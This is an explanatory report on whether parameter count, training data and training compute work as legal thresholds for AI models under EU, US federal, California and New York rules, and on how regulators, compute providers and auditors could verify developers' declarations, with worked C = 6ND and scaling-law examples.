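# Parameter count and training data as regulatory metrics for AI models, and whether third parties can verify them

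## What parameter count, training data and compute are, and who would check them

An AI model that writes text or computer code is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, together with a program that combines them with a user's input to produce an answer. Laws that place duties on only some of these models need a way to tell them apart, and lawmakers have mostly used three properties: how many parameters the model has (parameter count), what material its developer used to set them (training data), and how much arithmetic that took (compute). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and an annex lets the regulator also consider the number of parameters and the quantity and quality of the data. A developer knows all three properties of its own model, but outsiders have a harder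 time establishing them, and how much harder depends on which one they want to check.

### Parameters, tokens and data sets

A model's parameters are the numbers in it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a process in which the developer repeatedly exposes the parameters, arranged in a pattern called the architecture, to a large amount of data, and the parameters change in response. The parameter count, written N, is the number of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is named for its 405 billion parameters.

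A dense model uses all its parameters to process each piece of input, but a mixture-of-experts model keeps many of its parameters in separate blocks and uses only a few of those blocks for each piece. Its active parameters (those used on a given piece) may therefore be a small part of the total. If a rule does not specify which parameters to count, a developer could truthfully report either the total or the active number.

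Language models take in text as tokens, which are often parts of words. Developers count training data in tokens, and D stands for the number of tokens a model processes in training. A training run is one execution of the training program, from the starting parameters to the saved result. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the largest runs usually last two to four months. Developers call the long first run pre-training. Shorter runs normally follow, including fine-tuning on smaller data sets and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program adjusts the parameters according to a score.

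The training data set is all the material used to train a model. Its size is not the same as D, the number of tokens processed in training, because a developer can put the same text through the model many times. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters whose developer went through 61 billion tokens of text 164 times. D was therefore about 10 trillion tokens, and using it to measure how much text the developer had collected would overstate the amount by a factor of 164.

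A rule about training data may concern its amount, its kind or its particular sources, and evidence that settles one of these often doesn't settle the others. For amount, a log of the tokens processed would be enough to establish D. For kind, someone has to look at the content or at a fair sample of it. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had a separate reporting duty for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a token count would not show whether a model's data was mainly of that kind. For sources, such as whether the developer used a particular publisher's books, the natural evidence is a record of where each file came from. Even full access to the data may leave questions open. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard for an auditor to tell whether a data set contains synthetic text (text written by an AI model), and harder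 still to guess which model wrote it.

### Training compute and the formula C = 6ND

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that rate for a week, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

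For a standard dense language model, one short approximation ties compute to the other two quantities:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token, added up over the two passes of training. In the forward pass, the model computes a prediction, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error, which takes twice as many operations, or four per parameter.

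*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth observation, counts the training operations per token for a single layer of a network, a matrix W with n parameters. Multiplying the layer's input by W takes 2n operations. The backward pass takes 2n to calculate how the error changes with the input, which is passed to the previous layer, and another 2n to calculate how the error changes with W, which determines how W is adjusted. The total is 6n per token. Summing over the layers, which have N parameters in total, and multiplying by D tokens gives 6ND. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the same calculation, counting two operations per active parameter in the forward pass and multiplying by three to include the backward pass.

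Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a little under two-thirds of the AI Act's 10^25.

The formula leaves out some computation, chiefly the part of the attention mechanism (which relates the tokens of a text to one another) that grows with the length of the text. This makes little difference at ordinary lengths. Erben and colleagues report 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B by the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 by a detailed count that allows for some very long training texts, a difference of about 6%. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so the short formula is easily accurate enough for its purposes.

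For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters. Reinforcement learning adds forward passes that the formula does not cover. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the model's answers, another to run a reference model over them, and the usual 6N per token for learning from them. If the reference model is the same size as the model being trained, the total is roughly 10N per token.

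C can be calculated from N and D, but N and D can't be recovered from C alone, because different pairs can give the same result. A model with 35 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens takes the same compute, 6.3 × 10^24, as one with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The Commission's worked examples, which describe widely used models without naming them, show roughly how much such pairs can differ in practice.

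| Model in the Commission's examples | Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.66 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion (61 billion, 164 times over) | 1.5 × 10^23 |

Model G has more than four times as many parameters as model C, but their compute figures differ by less than the error the European Commission allows in a single estimate. The Commission sees an advantage in combining size and data into one compute figure, because it can then set one threshold instead of two. That is reasonable for a rule about compute, but the combined figure is little help for a rule about size or data.

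C can also be calculated from hardware use, without knowing N, D or what the chips were computing. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60% for language models. At 40%, on Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the 6.3 × 10^24 operations in the example take about 4.4 million chip-hours, or about eleven days on 16,384 chips, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

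### Compute providers and workloads

Other than the developer, the compute provider, which supplies the chips, is best placed to do that second calculation. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses the term for any entity that gives access to computing power and infrastructure. Usually this is a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also counts firms such as Meta that mostly run their data centres for themselves, so that a developer cannot escape a duty by calling its use of chips internal. A workload is a particular piece of software, with its data, that a customer runs on a particular set of machines. Training a model is one workload, and answering users' questions with the finished model is another.

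An outsider can put an upper limit on training compute because providers bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed. Parameter count and training data are harder to verify because they are in the customer's code and files, which the provider does not ordinarily open.

Heim and colleagues conclude in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a compute provider cannot at present verify details of the code or data in a workload without looking at them directly. Yet Heim and Koessler, in what they call a first pass, rate parameter count "high" for external verifiability, level with training compute, and training data "medium to high". The two positions are compatible if the ranking assumes a checker who already has the model and its records. Counting parameters is then trivial, but getting that access is hard. Heim and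 Koessler's own case for compute as a metric relies on the fact that a provider can check it without seeing the architecture or the data.

### Declaration and verification

A declaration, however long and detailed, is a developer's unchecked statement about its model. Verification means testing that statement against evidence the developer does not control. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers may choose how to estimate compute, provided that they document their assumptions and that, in their own best judgement, the result is within the 30% margin.

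Regulators can at least check a declaration for internal consistency. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both estimates of compute, one from hardware and one from parameters and tokens, and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They concede that this would not expose fraud, because the developer supplies all the inputs, and that even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

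Parameter count and training data are harder to verify than compute. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model declares 35 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens. The parameter count is half the true one and the token count is double, so the compute figure is still correct. It matches the chip-hours, and it would match the provider's bill if the regulator obtained it. Even independent evidence of compute therefore can't expose the false declaration.

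A developer may also not declare a training run at all, which Erben and colleagues treat as a separate problem from understating one. To find an undeclared run, a regulator has to know who had enough chips to carry it out, which requires information about customers and data centres more than about any model.

### Who could do the checking

A third party, in this context, is anyone other than the developer who checks a declaration. The candidates start from very different positions.

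| Third party | What it normally has | What it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The developer's filings, and under some laws a power to demand more | Direct sight of the hardware, code and data |
| Compute provider | The customer's identity, the chips rented and the hours used, often with power and network measurements | The code, data and settings of the workload |
| Auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to open, or the law obliges it to open | Anything outside the agreed scope |
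| Court | Documents and testimony that it can order the parties to produce | Technical staff of its own, and any reason to look beyond the dispute |
| Outside researcher | Public statements and the finished model, through an interface or as a download | The training records and, for most models, the data |

The AI Act obliges developers to keep documentation on a model's design, training time and compute, and to hand it over on request. Erben and colleagues note that the authority, or a third party it trusts, would need access to the hardware to check this documentation without relying on the developer. To get the provider's records, a European regulator would also need either to enforce its law abroad or to get help from other governments, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

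Providers can ask customers what they intend to do with the chips. Egan and Heim warn that the answers are hard to verify, partly because training and running a model both take a lot of computing, and partly because some providers sell "confidential" services designed to make it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Providers may also not be independent of the developers of leading models. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud and technology companies or in partnership with them. When a developer owns the data centre, the same company supplies both the declaration and the usage record.

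When a developer publishes a model's parameters for download, anyone can count them, so outside researchers can verify the model's size. They still can't verify its training data, because the download need not include any of it.

Employees can give evidence to third parties, although they are not third parties themselves. Erben and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers at both developers and cloud companies. A cloud engineer may know that a very large training run took place, while someone on the developer's data team may know what data went into it.

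## Where laws use model size or training data as a test

EU and US rules on AI models refer to both parameter counts and training data, but a compute figure usually decides whether a duty applies. The rules use size and data as one factor among several, as a loose description of the models the drafters had in mind, or as a condition for a lower compute threshold. How to check a rule depends on its wording. Checking a minimum of one billion parameters requires counting them, while checking whether a model was trained "primarily" on biological data requires examining the data and deciding what "primarily" means.

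### Two tiers in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models into two tiers. Developers of any general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Model size and training data help determine which models fall into each tier.

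For the lower tier, Article 3 defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of tasks, without giving a number. The number is in recital 98, one of the law's opening explanatory passages, which courts use to interpret the articles but which impose no duties. By that recital's test, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data, without human labels. Anyone with a copy of the model could check the first part of the test by counting its parameters. The recital gives no number or other guidance on how much data counts as large.

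Under Article 51, a model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, or if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII. The first criterion is the number of parameters, and the second is "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens". The others are compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, market reach and the number of registered users. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion is decisive.

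The annex sets a threshold for market reach (a model is presumed to have a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have it) but none for parameters or tokens. This makes the size criterion easier to apply, because the Commission doesn't need to know whether a model has 69 or 71 billion parameters, and a rough estimate from outside might be enough. Data quality is harder to assess because it has no unit. The annex also allows substitutes for compute, such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training, all of which may leave evidence outside the developer's own files, but it lists none for the parameter count.

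Designation matters mainly for models below 10^25 operations, because the Act already presumes that models above that threshold have high-impact capabilities. A developer below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission itself would have to obtain the parameter count and information about the training data, mainly from documentation it can demand.

### How a billion parameters became 10^23 operations

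In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission replaced recital 98's test for the lower tier with a compute threshold. It now treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act's definition had given developers no specific criteria to check their models against, and the Commission thought a complete list of capabilities and tasks unworkable. It wanted a simple test because many small companies would have to apply it. Compute rises with both model size and the amount of training data, so one number could stand for both parts of the recital's test.

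To set the threshold, the Commission estimated the compute used to train eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters each. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final versions. Several of the draft's example models were below 10^23, but academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The Commission decided these models were unrepresentative and raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^23.

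The formula C = 6ND shows what this did to the recital's "large amount of data". For a model with exactly one billion parameters, 10^23 operations correspond to

D = 10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

or about 17 trillion tokens. Under the draft, 1.7 trillion would have been enough.

The compute test also sorts models differently from the test it replaced. The Commission's model A has 3.8 billion parameters, nearly four times the recital's minimum, but its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens, so its compute of 7.5 × 10^22 is below the threshold. Model C has 600 million parameters, below the recital's minimum, but its compute is above the threshold because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

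The guidelines allow exceptions to the 10^23 threshold. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations, and a model below 10^23 may be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines also don't bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The developer of a model like A therefore can't rely on the compute figure alone to stay out of the lower tier.

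The change made it harder to check models that anyone can download, because the download contains the parameters but usually not the token count or the hardware records. Checking became easier only for closed models whose compute provider a regulator can reach.

### What the Commission learns, and from whom

A developer whose model meets the 10^25 threshold, or foreseeably will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under the guidelines, the notification should include the compute estimate to two significant figures and a description of the method. It doesn't have to include the parameter or token count, even though the developer may have calculated compute from those two numbers.

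A model's size and training data may come up later if the developer contests the classification. The Act lets the developer argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission strongly advises the developer to support this argument with anything that bears on capability, including the number of parameters, the number of training examples and how it selected and processed the data. So the Commission may first learn about size and data from a developer that has an interest in making the model look less capable. If the Commission accepts the argument and later finds out that the information was wrong or misleading, it can reverse its decision.

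Even the compute figure depends partly on facts about the data. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission counts operations across all of development, including those used to generate synthetic training text. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the operations used to produce all 100. The developer may leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, because it can be impossible to tell from other public data. A third party checking the total would therefore need to know which training text was synthetic and whether it was public, which records of the main training run would not show.

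The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can request information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 92 it can ask for access to the model itself, including source code. That access should be enough to establish a parameter count, but it would not provide the training data. All these powers apply to the developer, and none lets the Commission obtain usage records from a compute provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on self-reported compute, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying it.

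The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation that Cuatrecasas describes as simplifying the Act's implementation (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The regulation did not change Article 51. The Commission's online text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, includes amendments up to 27 July 2026 and still gives the training compute threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations.

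The Commission can change that figure by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it adopts itself. In February, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were about to cross 10^25. If the Commission raised the threshold, more models would fall below it, and the parameter and data criteria in Annex XIII would matter more.

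### "Tens of billions of parameters" in US rules

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by parameter count. Such a model is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision, contains "at least tens of billions of parameters", is suited to a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The phrase "at least tens of billions" sets no exact minimum. A model with 20 billion parameters surely qualifies, and one with 12 billion might. The word "contains" suggests that all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model count, active or not, but the order did not specify this.

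The vagueness had few consequences for the order's own reporting duty, which was based on compute. The order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for which models were covered. Until it did, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies with models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Heim and Koessler note that no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations by July 2024. The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order.

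A rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have made the parameter wording matter more. It would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report within fifteen days when they knew that a foreign customer was training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, analysed the proposal in Welch's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024). He found its definition of such a model somewhat circular. Its only technical threshold was the order's "tens of billions of parameters", which he called "weirdly poorly specified", and it left out the order's compute thresholds.

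The proposal asked compute providers to recognise models by their size, which they ordinarily can't see. A provider could have asked the customer, but then the government would have received a foreign developer's declaration through an American company. The provider could instead have examined the workload, but Fist doubted that a French AI lab would want its American cloud company, often a direct competitor, tracking the models it was developing. He argued that providers needed a definition they could measure in advance, and that Commerce should say whether the order's compute thresholds applied. Commerce had left itself room to do so. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, quotes a passage of the proposal under which the technical criteria "may include" an amount of pre-training compute.

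The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order then removed the basis for the part about AI training. The identity checks are also based on an order Trump signed in 2021, which the revocation didn't affect. A further order required agencies to review everything they had done under the 2023 order, and the Institute for Law and AI article calls the rule's future uncertain. The review also covered a second proposal, from September 2024, that would have implemented the 2023 order's reporting duties for developers and cloud companies.

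### California and New York

The two state laws on the most advanced models do not use parameter counts. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Its only test of training data is that a foundation model must be trained on "a broad data set", with no size specified.

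New York's RAISE Act, in the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations but required the compute to cost more than $100 million. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, combined the same two figures, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The New York bill also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. It covered them if the existing model was above the threshold and the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. This provision is worded as a rule about method, but it is a test of training data, since anyone applying it would have to show that the data came from a particular model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, with a revenue test of $500 million.

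A state can check a company's revenue much more easily than anything about a model, and invoices record costs. Revenue and cost tests both spare small developers, but neither helps establish whether a large developer's model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 relies on penalties and whistleblower protection and has no procedure for measuring compute.

### Why drafters preferred compute

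Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law and AI article make the fullest arguments for compute as a legal test. Both treat it as a first filter to pick out models for closer review, and leave decisions about safeguards to later tests of what the model can do. A first filter has to be inexpensive and usable early, but it can be somewhat inaccurate because a model caught by mistake can be cleared on review.

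Heim and Koessler's provisional ranking of possible metrics puts compute level with or ahead of the other two on these points:

| | Parameter count | Amount and quality of data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Low to medium | Medium | Medium |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | High |
| Difficulty of circumvention | Medium | Medium to high | High |
| Correlation with cost | Medium to high | Medium to high | High |

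A developer knows the parameter count, the amount of training data and the compute before training begins, so timing does not favour compute over the other two. The metrics differ more in how easily developers can circumvent them. Developers can change a parameter count without much effect on what the model can do, for example by pruning, which removes parameters that contribute little. Cutting compute while using the same methods generally makes the model less capable, so a developer that avoids a compute threshold this way does roughly what the regulator wanted. The Institute for Law and AI article warns, however, that companies may find "creative ways" of accounting for compute while no industry standard exists for measuring it.

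The other attraction was that training with 10^25 or 10^26 operations costs too much for universities and small companies, so a threshold at that level exempts them without naming them. At the optimistic rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

Heim and Koessler also argue that a separate test for size would be largely redundant, because developers try to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and data in the best ratio. For a given architecture, the compute figure therefore implies the parameter count and, roughly, the amount of data. The Commission's examples are evidence against this, at least for small models. The developer of model C used 60,000 tokens per parameter, nearly 70 times the figure of about 870 for model A. Developers have good reason to depart from the best ratio for training, because a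 small model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the redundancy argument was not meant to cover data quality. It also doesn't cover the data's subject matter, which is what matters for some dangers.

### Biological data and small models

A model's training data can make it dangerous even if training took a small fraction of the compute used for a leading language model. The Institute for Law and AI article gives the example of MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for drug discovery. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents and new compounds predicted to be as deadly or worse. AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, also took far less compute to train than leading language models.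 A training-compute threshold near 10^25 or 10^26 operations would not cover models like these.

Executive Order 14110 was an attempt to close the gap. Its lower threshold, 10^23 operations, applied to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", chiefly DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that one model had reached this threshold by July 2024.

They are unsure that such a threshold makes sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also catch many developers. At the prices they use, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford. Data quality also matters much more for these tools, and researchers have not established how much the tools' abilities grow with compute. If more compute doesn't reliably mean more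 danger, the argument for using it as a filter fails in this field.

Verification is also a problem. For models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations, the order's reporting duty depended entirely on the make-up of the training data, so a developer could have escaped it by making a false statement about the data, whatever a cloud company confirmed about compute. The Institute for Law and AI article concedes that verifying how much biological data a developer used may be technically difficult, and adds that nobody has settled how much should bring a model trained on mixed data into scope.

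Even an honest developer would have trouble applying the word "primarily". Suppose it trains a ten-billion-parameter model once on one trillion tokens of ordinary text and fifteen times on 100 billion tokens of protein sequences. Biological sequences make up 9% of the data set but 60% of the tokens processed. Training takes 1.5 × 10^23 operations, so the model is covered if "primarily" refers to tokens processed but not if it refers to the data set. A checker would need to know what the data was and how often the developer repeated each part.

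None of the laws described here, including California's and New York's, has replaced the biological threshold since the revocation. Annex XIII of the AI Act gives biological sequences as an example of an input type that the Commission should consider, but it can designate only general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines exclude models built solely for weather forecasting or playing chess, even at 10^24 operations, and would probably exclude a model that only designs proteins for the same reason.

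## How well size and data stand for capability, and why they are hard to count

Lawmakers use parameter and token counts mainly as signs of what a model can do. For language models, the theoretical basis for this is the scaling law, which predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of its training data. But the law covers only the first stage of training, and only for a fixed set of methods. Developers have since added other stages and improved the methods, so models with the same counts can now have very different capabilities. The counts are also ambiguous, so two honest people can get different numbers for the same model.

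### Loss, size and data

In pre-training, a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Researchers call its average error the loss. By fitting a formula to the results of many training runs, they can predict the loss from the parameter count N and the number of tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) describes the three terms as irreducible error, error from limited model size and error from limited data. The first remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second shrinks as N grows and the third as D grows. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the runs.

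Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues established this kind of regularity in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a paper from OpenAI. They concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and outperformed it. A threshold of 100 billion parameters would have covered Gopher but not Chinchilla, the stronger model.

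Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With these constants, the formula gives the following losses for four models that each take 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, including the 70-billion and 35-billion models compared earlier.

| Parameters | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
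| 700 billion | 1.5 trillion | 0.038 | 0.160 | 1.888 |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 0.083 | 0.084 | 1.857 |
| 35 billion | 30 trillion | 0.106 | 0.069 | 1.865 |
| 7 billion | 150 trillion | 0.183 | 0.044 | 1.917 |

Small differences in loss matter. By the same formula, the 35-billion model does about as well as a scaled-down version of the 70-billion model trained with three-quarters of the compute, and the 7-billion model does about as well as one trained with a seventh. Still, a developer can halve the parameter count with little effect on performance, and the largest model in the table isn't the best. Neither N nor D alone ranks these models correctly. Measured by compute, all four are equal, which is roughly right for the middle two and less so for the others.

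The constants are also specific to DeepMind's text, architecture and training method. A developer that improves any of these gets a lower loss from the same N and D.

### What later practice changed

The 2022 ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) says that this cost has overtaken the cost of training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If users put 100 trillion tokens through the 70-billion-parameter model, that takes 1.4 × 10^25 operations, more than twice as many as its training took. The 35-billion-parameter model would need half as many, and the saving of 7 × 10^24 operations is larger than the whole training run, which justifies its slightly higher loss. The European Commission's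 model C has 60,000 tokens per parameter, 3,000 times the 2022 ratio.

Distillation also weakens the connection between size and capability. A small model that learns from a larger model's outputs benefits from the computation that went into the larger one, but its own N and D don't reflect that computation. But when Xiao and colleagues compared some models with versions compressed by distillation and pruning, the compressed versions usually had less capability per parameter than the originals.

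Reinforcement learning has probably made the biggest difference to how well size and data stand for capability. The scaling law describes only pre-training. In 2024 that seemed enough to Heim and Koessler, who recommended counting only pre-training compute. They wrote that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

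Figures from the two leading American developers now show how much capability can change while the loss stays the same. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's pre-training losses and proposed using loss to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing its losses and explaining what they leave out. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, presents the losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of results on many benchmarks.

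| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within one company, because each company measures them on its own text. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss barely changed while the score rose by 22 points, and much of that gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but a lower score. Kaplan objects that a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The objection applies more strongly to parameter counts, because reinforcement learning changes the values of a model's parameters but not how many there are.

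Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also combines many benchmarks, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincides with the spread of reinforcement learning and of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that since early 2026 OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that capability scores did not speed up to match. So even someone who could calculate a model's loss exactly from N and D would not have a stable way to convert it into a capability score.

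Models do better on hard reasoning problems when they generate more tokens before they answer. A model's capability can therefore vary with how much computation its user pays for, even when its parameters and training data are fixed.

### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Xiao and colleagues measured how much capability developers get out of each parameter. They trained six small reference models, from 5 million to 830 million parameters, and fit a curve that predicts benchmark score from size. For any other model, they used the curve to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to reach the same score. They divided this estimate by the model's actual parameter count and called the result its capability density. A 7-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 14-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

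They applied the measure to 29 open base models (models before fine-tuning), using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density on record doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they named the Densing Law. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, from February 2024, matched or beat Mistral-7B, from September 2023, with about 35% of the parameters. Other work, including *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), gives the doubling time as 3.5 months, but that paper finds no such gain in the recall of facts.

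At 3.3 months per doubling, density grows about twelvefold in a year. A year after a threshold is set at 20 billion parameters, a model with about 1.6 billion would match the capability that the threshold was set to capture. This is the extreme case because the trend follows the densest models, not typical ones. Xiao and colleagues also say that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Their reference size assumes one trillion training tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion gets a higher density partly from the extra text, which takes more compute to train on.

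A compute threshold should therefore go out of date more slowly than a parameter threshold, though it still does so. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites older research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 a year. Had that rate held from October 2023, when President Biden set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, a developer in December 2026 could have matched a 2023 model at that threshold with about 5 × 10^24 operations.

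Kaplan's statement suggests that this worry applies in practice. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outside estimates had typically been too high. He attributes this to algorithmic progress, which has been the main source of growth in capability in recent years. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any single run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its research.

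Models trained with less than 10^26 operations fall outside California's SB 53, however capable they are. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A regulator that measured a company's total compute would count these uses, but one that measured only each model's final training run would miss much of that compute.

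The outside estimates went wrong for reasons that bear on N and D. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov revised a guess about Anthropic's Opus 4 series. The old guess was 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each, which gives

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

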